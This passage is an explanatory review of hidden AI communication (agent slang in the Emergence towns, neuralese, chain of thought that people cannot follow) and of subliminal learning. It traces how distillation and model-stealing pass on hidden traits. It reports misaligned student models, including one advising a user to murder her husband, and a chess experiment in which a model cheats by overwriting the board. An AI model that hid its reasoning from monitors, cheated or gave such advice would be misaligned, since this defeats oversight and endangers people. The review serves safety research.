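H is 1 if every number is equally common and 0 if only one ever appears. An agent that used only four of 100 numbers, equally often, would score log 4 / log 100 ≈ 0.30. In single-round games with decimal numbers, H was between 0.39 and 0.54 when agents had been told to communicate, about 0.96 when they had not, and 0.98 for numbers from an ordinary random-number generator.

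The instruction clearly changed the numbers, but a low score doesn't show that they carried a message. An agent that always sent 7 would score 0 and tell its partner nothing. In one of the single-round games, the rate of cooperation was about the same whichever channel the agents had, so there is no sign that the agents used the numbers in that game. The gap between 0.96 and 0.98 is small but consistent across the games. GPT-4o's numbers kept a slight structure even when they weren't meant to communicate anything. The teacher's number lists in the owl experiment might have done the same.

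### The Emergence towns

In September 2026 a New York company, Emergence, reported that agents had developed expressions of their own in simulated towns. According to Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the platform is meant to let agents run for weeks so that researchers can see effects that short tests miss. Baronchelli notes that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

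SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which eighty AI agents lived in eight towns for sixteen days. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mix of them. The agents had roles, memories, a currency and reputation scores. In the mixed town, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean a check by someone with no stake in the outcome. Agents running on OpenAI's models used "clean null" to mean a verified absence of any effect. Agents running on a Mistral model used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times as a warning that past actions would count.

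The most quoted figures are the shares of messages that human reviewers could not follow. SmarterArticles reports that in the first days these shares reached about 55 per cent for Gemini agents, 50 per cent for OpenAI's, over 40 per cent for Claude and 20 per cent for DeepSeek. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents stayed broadly readable.

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) summarised this as up to half of messages becoming unintelligible to humans. That figure is roughly right for the worst cases, but readers could easily take it as typical. The title of Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Baronchelli points out that the study did not show agents deliberately hiding their conversations or inventing an entirely new language.

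The measure also depends on what the reviewers already know. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The phrase is baffling on its own, but a reader who knows that "cold hands" are independent reviewers can work out that the paper went through three reviews. Many people would also fail to follow messages between engineers at a company they had just joined. A more informative test would give reviewers a glossary and the earlier messages, then count what they still couldn't follow.

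Some of this text might remain unreadable. Baronchelli says that the messages included compressed text and shared metaphors, but also technical jargon with no clear referent. A glossary can't explain a term that refers to nothing in particular, and other agents may not have understood it either. SmarterArticles describes the style as compression, which explains only part of it. The sentence about cold hands is longer than "a paper that passed three independent reviews and improved each time", and sounds more like slang than shorthand.

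The Mistral agents' messages were readable even though they repeated a stock phrase thousands of times, so new expressions don't always make a conversation unreadable. The differences between models are uncertain, because Emergence ran each town only once. Agents copy what they have recently seen, so an odd phrase from one agent on the first day could shape a whole town's speech, and another run with the same model might turn out quite differently.

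When SmarterArticles published its account on 23 September, Emergence had released the configuration files and interactive replays but not the full transcripts, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis. Baronchelli's group later tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and Moltbook. Most names stayed local, but a few spread more widely. About half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks reappeared in April or later. In one town, an agent made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. A person would have to find out what the tool counted as a proper test to interpret that result.

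### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If reinforcement learning scores only the answer, the reward does not favour readable steps, just as the 2017 negotiators were not rewarded for sticking to English. A 2025 research agenda that Baronchelli cites distinguishes three ways written reasoning can become hard to monitor. The wording can drift from normal language, ordinary-looking text can hide a message, or the reasoning can proceed in terms foreign to people.

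Odd text from a language model is easy to mistake for a language. It could be useful notes, a habit that happened to accompany correct answers in training, or noise, and readers can't tell which from its appearance alone. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* describes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "seemingly inventing their own internal language", and quotes Anthropic's account of how it studies new models during reinforcement learning.

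A researcher could test whether the unreadable passages help a model answer by removing them and letting the model finish. If its accuracy stayed the same, the passages probably didn't help. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the model might have lost information, or the gap itself might have disrupted it, much as a blank channel can disrupt agents that never needed the messages. Each extra token also gives a model another round of computation before it answers, so even a meaningless one might help. Replacing the passages with readable paraphrases of the same length would be a better test than deleting them.

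Language models can reason usefully in text that isn't normal prose. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a system in which models invent compact symbolic languages for reasoning, without regard for human readability. The system keeps languages that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens, and a separate model chooses which language to use on each question, or spends more steps on harder ones. The system used about three to six times fewer tokens than ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, with similar accuracy. But the researchers asked for these languages and selected them for usefulness, so we can't infer from this result whether odd text that appears unprompted is also useful.

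### Vectors instead of words

"Neuralese" originally referred to vectors, or lists of numbers, rather than to strange text. Jacob Andreas and coauthors suggested the word in 2017 for the vectors that neural agents learned to pass to one another. A language model computes such vectors in its layers for every token. Normally it uses them to choose the next token and passes only that token to another model. In neuralese, it passes the vector instead.

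A vector can carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. This is an upper limit, since much of the vector may be redundant or useless to the receiver. The receiver must also be able to interpret the numbers. Two copies of one model use each position in a vector the same way, but separately trained networks generally don't, so engineers may have to train a translator between them.

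Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, reports a July 2026 study in which agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text. The wordless agents also produced 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer tokens and were up to 14.6 per cent more accurate. They were experimental systems built to communicate this way. Agents that can only send text cannot start exchanging activations by themselves, no matter how much slang they develop.

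In December 2026 Microsoft warned about neuralese in its report *AI Safety Can't Wait*. According to Baronchelli, the report used the word for any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them. Scribner's article for Axios opens by saying that agents are already talking to each other in their own language. But it quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, making a different claim, that AI developers are building models that increasingly reason internally instead of writing out their steps. Scribner adds that Smith did not say which agents communicate in neuralese or how widespread it is.

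Microsoft's broad definition makes such warnings hard to check, because evidence for one kind of unreadable communication can seem to support claims about another. The Emergence messages that reviewers couldn't follow would count as neuralese under that definition, but not in the 2017 sense, since the agents wrote them in words. A person can learn what "cold read" means from a transcript, but two models that exchange only vectors leave no transcript, so people need tools that translate the models' internal activity into words. Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its models from reasoning in neuralese or using it to communicate with other AI systems.

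## What distillation was known to carry before 2025

Long before the owl experiment, distillation researchers had found that student models could learn more from a teacher than the training examples seemed to contain. In the earliest case, the examples left out one digit. In later cases, the examples had little or nothing to do with what the student learned.

### The digit that the student never saw

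Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on digits shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer, made 146 errors when trained alone but only 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft labels. It recovered most of the teacher's advantage without training on any shifted digits.

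The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it already recognised 87 per cent of threes. Most of the errors occurred because the student, having seen no threes in training, had learned a bias that made "3" too unlikely for any picture. When the researchers raised that bias by 3.5, the errors fell to 109, with only 14 on threes, so the student recognised 98.6 per cent of them. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best test result, which inflates the figure slightly. But the change added the same constant for every picture, so it couldn't have taught the student what a 3 looks like.

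The student got that knowledge from the soft labels on other digits. Suppose the only classes are 2, 3 and 7, and the training set has two pictures of a 2. One looks a little like a 3 and the other a little like a 7:

| | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, first picture | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Teacher, second picture | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Student so far, either picture | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

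The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class i is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for that class and qᵢ is the student's. At T = 1, the gradient for "3" is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 on the first picture, so a gradient step raises the logit. On the second picture it is +0.05, so the step lowers the logit. To match both labels, the student has to respond to whatever makes the first 2 look more like a 3. With hard labels, the target for "3" would be 0 and the gradient +0.10 on both pictures, so the student would learn nothing about threes from the difference between them.

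In a more extreme test, the student trained only on sevens and eights. It misclassified 47.3 per cent of all test digits, but only 13.2 per cent after the researchers lowered its biases for 7 and 8.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named this kind of information in a set of slides, *Dark knowledge*. The slides also describe a speech recogniser trained on 3 per cent of the usual data. It correctly classified at most 44.5 per cent of short stretches of sound without soft labels, but 57.0 per cent with them, close to the 58.9 per cent of the model that supplied the labels.

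Anyone can see dark knowledge in the teacher's full list of probabilities, which shows which 2s the teacher gives a higher probability of being a 3. The student network trained on digits had fewer units per layer than its teacher, so the two could not have started from the same weights.

### Weaknesses, invariances and biases

Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise digits, as they intended. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for properties that a student picks up from its teacher without anyone intending it. They compared distilled students with an independent student, a network of the same design trained without a teacher. Most of their tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of their three distillation methods matched the teacher's output probabilities, and the other two matched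 its internal activations.

Ojha and colleagues first altered test photographs to fool the teacher, kept the ones that succeeded, and showed them to the students. These photographs fooled the independent student 44.2 per cent of the time and the distilled students 48 to 52 per cent. The attack used the teacher's weights and gradients, which the students never had access to. To check whether distillation simply makes networks easier to fool, they attacked another set of students with photographs made for an unrelated network. These photographs fooled the distilled and independent students about equally often.

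Distillation had a real but small effect, adding 4 to 8 percentage points. The independent student already shared much of the teacher's weakness, as expected of networks that learn the same faint patterns from the same data.

The effect was larger for colour. The researchers trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It then gave the same answer to an original and a recoloured version 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the independent student. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities reached 82.1 per cent, although it never saw a recoloured photograph during training. When the teacher had no colour training either, its students scored considerably lower, so the improvement came largely from the colour-trained teacher and not from distillation in general.

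A student can pick up a bias in the same way. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify faces by gender on data that left it less accurate for one racial group. A network trained without a teacher on the student's own dataset was about equally accurate for every group. Distillation on that same dataset raised the student's overall accuracy, but accuracy rose less for the group on which the teacher did poorly.

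What passed from teacher to student depended heavily on the types of network involved. A convolutional network applies small filters across an image, while a transformer lets every patch of the image influence every other. When the teacher was a transformer and the student convolutional, photographs that fooled the teacher fooled the distilled and independent students about equally often. Some resistance to colour changes did pass from a transformer to a convolutional student, but less than between two convolutional networks. Ojha and colleagues suspect that the built-in differences between the two types were too large for current distillation methods to overcome.

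### Why a few outputs can reveal so much

Ojha and colleagues explain these results with a linear classifier, for which the argument is exact. Suppose the teacher computes

z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1

and labels an input positive if z is above 0. The student has the same form but unknown weights. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the teacher's z is 1, 4 and −1. A student that matches all three values must have a bias of 1 and weights of 3 and −2. It is then identical to the teacher on every input, including ones that neither has seen. A student that gets only the labels (positive, positive, negative) could settle on z = x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 instead, which fits them equally well but disagrees with the teacher at (−0.5, 0). With m weights and a bias, m + 1 suitably varied examples are enough to fix everything.

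A deep network can match the teacher on the training examples in many more ways, so this argument suggests only a tendency. Studies of resistance to adversarial attack show how unreliable this tendency can be. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) reports that a teacher trained to resist attacks classified 44.46 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its students trained only on unaltered photographs, but on attacked ones they scored 40.13 per cent if they had the teacher's design and 38.21 per cent if they had a smaller one. Students of an ordinary teacher scored 0. But a larger teacher that scored 45.75 per cent produced a student that scored only 5.46 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a teacher that scored 28.36 per cent produced a student that scored 1.30 per cent.

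Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, concluded that standard distillation does not preserve resistance to adversarial attacks. Their ImageNet student scored 1.5 per cent under attack. When they also trained it to match how the teacher's loss changed with each pixel, it scored 37.5 per cent. The training loss may explain part of their disagreement with Goldblum and colleagues, whose students normally trained on the teacher's outputs alone. Shao and colleagues gave the correct labels and the teacher's outputs equal weight, and Goldblum and colleagues had found that the transfer shrank rapidly once the loss included correct labels.

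### Copying a classifier with the wrong pictures

The inputs in the linear example did not have to be relevant to the task. Researchers who study model stealing have tested whether this is also true of real networks. The attacker they study can send inputs to a company's model and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights or training data. The attacker trains a copy on those outputs, which is distillation without the company's consent.

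Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried this on four image classifiers. They sent each one 60,000 random photographs from ImageNet and trained a copy on the probabilities the classifier returned. The table shows how many of the original's classes are also among ImageNet's 1,000, and the accuracy of both networks on the original task.

| Task (Orekondy and colleagues) | Classes in ImageNet | Original | Copy |
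|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

With this and another general collection of photographs, the copies kept between 81 and 96 per cent of the original's accuracy. The object classifier had a class for Homer Simpson, but the ordinary photographs it assigned to that class had no visible connection with him. The copy still did well on real test pictures, and when it made a mistake, it might confuse one comic character with another.

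Some of these tests used photographs that were closer to the original training data than "unrelated" suggests. ImageNet has few of the 200 bird species but does have other birds, and when Orekondy and colleagues let the attack learn which photographs to send to the bird classifier, it mostly selected birds and other animals. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) retested the attack and attributed much of the benefit of ImageNet photographs to their similarity to the original training data. The eye-disease classifier is the best evidence for transfer through unrelated data, since none of its classes appear in ImageNet and guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy.

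Orekondy and colleagues also started both the originals and the copies from networks already trained on ImageNet, so a copy could recognise shapes and textures before it was trained on any of the original's outputs. In the main tests the two networks also had the same design, and may well have started from identical weights. Copying worked between different designs too, so identical weights were not essential. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attacker as building on publicly available pretrained networks, and a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that the attack did well provided that both the original and the copy used pretrained networks.

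### A single photograph

In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained students from random weights on a single photograph. To get enough training data from it, they cut out many patches, rotated and slanted them, changed their colours and blended them together. The student had to match the teacher's probabilities for each patch.

A student trained on patches of one detailed picture of a city reached 69.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.5 per cent for its teacher. The picture contained almost none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, yet the student developed a unit that responded most strongly to images resembling pandas. Asano and Saeed suggest that the student learned many small features from the patches and that a real object triggers several of them at once. The teacher and student had different designs, so they did not share starting weights.

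The probabilities carried much of this information. When the student received only the teacher's top answer for each patch, its accuracy was 43.8 per cent. The picture mattered even more, as tests with several source images on two smaller collections show:

| Source image (Asano and Saeed) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| Space telescope picture | 88.2% | 39.7% |
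| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% |
| City | 93.1% | 64.9% |
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% |

Even when trained on noise, the student learned a good deal about CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10 per cent. But on ImageNet, a student trained on noise scored 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing. The linear example depended on varied inputs, and noise may not vary in ways that matter to a deep network. If the teacher gives almost the same output for every patch of noise, the student has almost nothing to learn from.

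### Nonsense questions

The same attack works on language models. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied models they had fine-tuned themselves from BERT, Google's publicly released language model. One of these classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers sent it 67,349 strings of random words, which would have cost about 62 dollars on a commercial service, and trained a copy on its answers. The original classified 93.1 per cent of real reviews correctly, and the copy 90.1 per cent.

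Another model answered questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. Krishna and colleagues sent it passages of random words, with questions built from words in the passage, such as "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?", and trained a copy on its answers. On real questions, the original scored 90.6 on a measure of overlap with the correct phrase, where 100 is perfect. The copy scored 79.1, or 85.8 with ten times as many queries. But a copy of a model that answered yes-or-no questions about a passage learned nothing useful from random words.

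People could make little sense of the training data. Krishna and colleagues gave three volunteers nonsense questions that several versions of the original model had all answered the same way. The volunteers chose the same phrase as the models only about 22 per cent of the time, whereas they matched the correct answers to real questions 77 per cent of the time.

As in Nakkiran's experiments with images, the useful part of the signal was the part that separately trained networks shared, rather than a code private to one model. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the original model that differed only in their random seed, then compared their answers. The overlap between versions was 90.4 on real test questions and 41.2 on random words. Copies learned more from nonsense questions on which the versions agreed than from those on which they disagreed.

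The researchers also changed what the copy started from. In the table, XLNet is a different pretrained language model, and QANet is a network that started with random weights except for ready-made numerical representations of words. The middle column gives results for real Wikipedia passages with scrambled questions.

| Student (Krishna and colleagues) | Real data | Wikipedia passages | Random words |
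|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| XLNet | 92.8 | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| QANet | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.9 |

When trained on random words instead of real data, BERT lost 11.5 points, XLNet 11.9 and QANet 23.7. Students pretrained on language, as BERT and XLNet were, could learn the task from nonsense much more easily. They did not need the same base model as their teacher, since XLNet, which had a different one, lost hardly more than BERT.

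A matching base may still have helped a little. When the student started from the smaller of two versions of BERT, it scored 83.0 with a teacher made from the same version and 81.2 with one made from the larger, even though the larger version generally makes a better model. Size could also explain the difference, since a small teacher may be easier for a small student to imitate.

A student can even outperform its teacher by drawing on what its base model already knows. In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues fine-tuned a base model trained on many languages, using gibberish labelled by a model that handled only one language. The copy learned the task from these labels and performed it far better than its teacher in several other languages. Its knowledge of those languages must have come from the base model.

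Krishna and colleagues report that in 2019 Nicholas Roberts and coauthors copied a handwritten-digit classifier with high accuracy, using images in which every pixel was random. They also mention failures with deeper networks, which tend to assign most noise images to one class. This experiment and Wallace's, which used clothing pictures labelled by a digit classifier, show that a student could learn to read digits without training on any.

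### Networks that synchronise

In 2002 the physicists Ido Kanter and Wolfgang Kinzel, with Eran Kanter, proposed that two people could agree on a secret key by letting two small neural networks learn from each other, with no other task. In the usual version of the scheme, the networks have the same design but start from different random weights, which are whole numbers between −L and L. At each step the two people give both networks the same random input and openly share each network's single output, +1 or −1. If the outputs match, each network moves some of its weights up or down by 1, depending on the input and the output; otherwise neither network changes. After enough steps the two sets of weights are identical and can serve as the key.

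The limit L brings the weights together. Suppose L is 3, and a weight is 1 in one network and 3 in the other. If a step would raise both by 1, the 1 becomes 2 but the 3 stays at the limit, so the gap shrinks. Steps that move both weights in the same direction never widen the gap, but a step that moves the weight in only one network can reopen it after it has closed.

An eavesdropper can train a third network on the same inputs and outputs, but it usually synchronises more slowly, because the partners update their networks whenever they agree with each other, even if the eavesdropper's network disagrees. Later in 2002, however, Alexander Klimov, Anton Mityagin and Adi Shamir described several ways to break the scheme.

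Like the eavesdropper, the student in distillation learns from a network that doesn't adapt to it. Still, the scheme shows that a network's outputs on meaningless inputs can carry enough information to reproduce its weights, even when each output is a single bit. The scheme uses very small networks of identical design, and the weights it reproduces don't encode any learned task.

### Marks that survive training

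Other researchers planted signals in training data so that they could tell later whether someone had used it. Krishna and colleagues tested a crude version as a defence against copying. Their model compared pairs of sentences, and they made it give a wrong answer to 0.1 per cent of the attacker's queries. The copy's accuracy on real data fell only from 77.8 to 77.3 per cent. Because the copy had memorised particular examples, it gave the planted wrong answer 52.8 per cent of the time when they repeated the altered queries, or 87.2 per cent after longer training. A copy that had never trained on the wrong answers gave them only 2.8 per cent of the time.

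A mark can also be spread across many training examples. In 2020 Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues made "radioactive data". For each class of image, they chose a random direction in a network's internal activations and slightly altered some of the images so that their activations moved in that direction. A classifier trained on these images gives that direction extra weight. In a space of 512 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 between the classifier's weights and the chosen direction would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers could detect the mark when only 1 per cent of the training images carried it, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm.

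Tom Sander and colleagues found a similar effect in text in 2024. Some language models watermark their output by using a secret key to favour certain tokens at each step. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If half of all tokens are favoured by chance, 1,000 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 500 favoured ones, give or take 16, so 600 would be strong evidence of a watermark. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on watermarked text and found that it picked up a weak preference for the same tokens. With access to the model's weights, they could detect this preference when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked, with a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 that such a result would arise by chance.

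The watermark result is the closest of these precedents to the owl experiment. A language model wrote text that looked ordinary to readers, and a student model trained on that text picked up a hidden habit. But the habit was a way of choosing tokens, and every watermarked passage contained examples of it, so ordinary imitation is enough to explain why the student learned it.

### What nobody had tested

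Apart from the synchronising networks, which had no task, all these students trained on the same kind of output that the researchers later tested. Orekondy and colleagues sent the eye-disease classifier photographs that had nothing to do with eyes, but for each one it returned a probability for every grade of the disease. The student that never saw a 3 still received a probability of "3" for every picture. In the owl experiment, by contrast, the number lists have no entry for animals. Cloud and colleagues' 2025 digit experiment, which used noise images, also excluded the digit outputs from the student's training.

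These experiments also did not isolate the effect of the starting weights. Krishna and colleagues compared different base models, but those models also differed in size or design. Isolating the effect would require training two students of the same design on the same outputs, one starting from the teacher's initial weights and the other from different ones.

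## Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues' study of subliminal learning, which Nature published in April 2026, closed both of the gaps that earlier distillation research had left.

### From a prompt to a preference

In the main experiment, the researchers make both the teacher and the student from one language model, called the reference model. To create the teacher, they add a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reproduces the prompt for cats, which begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" and then instructs the model to put that love into its answers. The teacher then continues number lists such as 145, 267, 389. A filter rejects replies that contain words, wrong separators or too many numbers.

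The student is a fresh copy of the reference model and never gets the cat prompt. Fine-tuning raises the probability the student assigns to the teacher's numbers after each request. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in many wordings and count how often it answers "cat".

A control student trains in the same way on numbers from the reference model without the cat prompt, because training on numbers alone might change a model's answers about animals whatever the teacher liked. Cloud and colleagues also tested students of teachers that loved other animals. With one or two exceptions, these students hardly ever named the target animal, according to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026). In that paper's own reproduction, which reused the original code, each teacher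 wrote 30,000 replies, and the student trained on 10,000 that passed the filter.

The numbers must depend on the prompt, or the two students would learn the same thing. Hu and colleagues measured this dependence with the open model Qwen. An untrained copy predicted the teachers' replies with an average loss of 0.410 when it had the teacher's prompt and 0.516 when it had its default prompt. They also proved that, on average over unfiltered replies, no other prompt gives a lower loss than the teacher's own. The student can lower its loss by absorbing some of the prompt's effect into its weights. This doesn't fully explain why it comes to like cats, since many different changes to the weights could fit the same numbers.

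### How large the effect is

The best-known results come from experiments that used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. Students also picked up preferences from computer code the teacher had written.

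Preferences for some animals do not transfer. Nief and colleagues note that, with Qwen, the original study found transfer only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. The effects were much larger for politicians. A student of a teacher prompted to favour Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control.

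The reproduction also shows that training changed the students in ways that the percentages for favourite animals do not measure. About 99 per cent of the Qwen control's responses clearly chose one animal, compared with about half of the responses from students of animal-loving teachers. The students' other responses were neither proper answers nor refusals, and some expressed the trait in another form.

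### Misaligned teachers

Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, trained to behave in harmful or unwanted ways. The filter for these teachers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Students trained on the remaining numbers were still more likely to give harmful answers. One student advised a user who had had enough of their husband to kill him, and Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from that answer. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity.

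In another version of the experiment, misaligned teachers wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Brodsky writes in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that these looked correct in content and format, and the researchers filtered them as well. Students trained on the solutions gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Developers often train models on other models' worked solutions, so this version is closer to real practice than the one with lists of numbers. However, it is weaker evidence for a hidden signal, because a page of reasoning has much more room for a subtle hint that a filter could miss.

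*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports that misalignment passed from teacher models to student models through filtered, harmless text. The students misbehaved less often than their teachers, probably because the filter had removed the openly misaligned outputs.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether number sequences could pass on a tendency to cheat. They used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They made a teacher cheat by adding a fixed "steering vector" to its internal activations, and then had it write number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. However, the students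 learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, not just from the number sequences.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that their original study had tested only simple traits. Dubiński and colleagues found that a skill can also pass through ordinary text. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed anything to do with counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student, trained on an untrained model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6 per cent.

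### Looking for clues in the numbers

The simplest explanation for the transfer is that the filters missed clues to the trait, as Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American she suspected. Cloud and colleagues had looked for such clues without success, by reading examples themselves and, VentureBeat reports, by asking other AI models to identify the trait from the data. Cloud said that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait.

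van der Weijden and colleagues made a separate check by training a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both sets of lists overused numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, so this habit had nothing to do with pandas.

The lists can still contain information about the trait when a search fails to find it. Hu and colleagues used gradient descent to find an input to Qwen that made the lists easier to predict, then had Qwen put that input into words. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. A search that uses a model's weights can evidently recover a trait that the model fails to identify when asked directly.

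Cloud and colleagues also put the teacher's examples in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. The model did not take on the preference, so the transfer seems to depend on gradient steps.

### Changing the base model

If the lists contained a hint about owls that any capable reader could pick up, a student model from another company should pick it up too. Brodsky reports that data from GPT-4.1 nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a student based on Qwen2.5. VentureBeat says the successful student was GPT-4.1 rather than nano. Brodsky's version fits better with what Cloud told both outlets, which is that using different base models for the teacher and student should be enough to prevent the effect.

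Qwen could learn at least some animal preferences from Qwen's own numbers, so a general inability to learn this way doesn't explain its failure with GPT-4.1 nano's data. As in a cross-pairing test, this makes an overlooked hint in the data much less likely, but doesn't rule one out for every trait and every kind of data.

Transfer usually requires the two models to have the same starting weights as well as the same architecture. Some reports mention only the architecture, but two networks with identical layers can start from unrelated random weights, which makes them different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models with different starting weights, though. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on numbers from a Qwen model that favoured cats named the cat in a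 few per cent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80 per cent for a Qwen student.

### Learning digits from noise

To find out whether the effect was peculiar to language models, Cloud and colleagues looked for it in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times as follows:

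1. They built a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stood for the digits, and the other three stood for nothing.
2. They trained one copy, the teacher, on pictures of digits, using only the ten digit outputs in the loss.
3. They gave the teacher 60,000 images of random noise and took its three extra outputs for each one.
4. They trained a second copy, the student, to match those three outputs on the noise. It began with the weights that the teacher had before its training.
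5. They tested the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

The student classified 55.28 per cent of digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. The student had trained on no digits or labels. It also never received the teacher's probability for any digit, so it lacked the dark knowledge that helped Hinton and colleagues' student.

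The three extra outputs correspond to the number lists, and recognising digits corresponds to liking owls. The teacher's training set no target values for the extra outputs, but they changed anyway because the network computes them from the same hidden layers as the digit outputs, and training had changed those layers. To match the extra outputs, the student has to adjust its own hidden layers.

The student's success also depends on the weights that connect its last hidden layer to the ten digit outputs, which training leaves at their random starting values. These weights can give sensible answers once the student's hidden layers come to resemble the teacher's, but only because the teacher's output weights began with the same values. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random values for these connections, and its accuracy fell to chance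 however many extra outputs it had trained on. Matching the teacher's starting weights mattered less in the hidden layers.

### One small step

Cloud and colleagues supported these experiments by proving that if the teacher and student share their starting weights, a single small gradient step on the teacher's outputs never moves the student against the teacher's own change.

Suppose both networks start with weights w, and the teacher's training adds a small change D, so that its weights are w + D. Let J be the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, for whatever inputs the student will train on. Each row of J belongs to one output and each column to one weight. Since D is small, the outputs differ by approximately

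teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ JD

Take the student's loss to be half the sum of the squared differences. By the chain rule, its gradient at the shared start is −JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. A gradient step with learning rate η goes the opposite way, so it changes the student's weights by

ηJᵀJD

To check whether this agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results. This sum, the inner product, is positive if the changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones. Here it is

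D · (ηJᵀJD) = η(JD) · (JD) = η||JD||²

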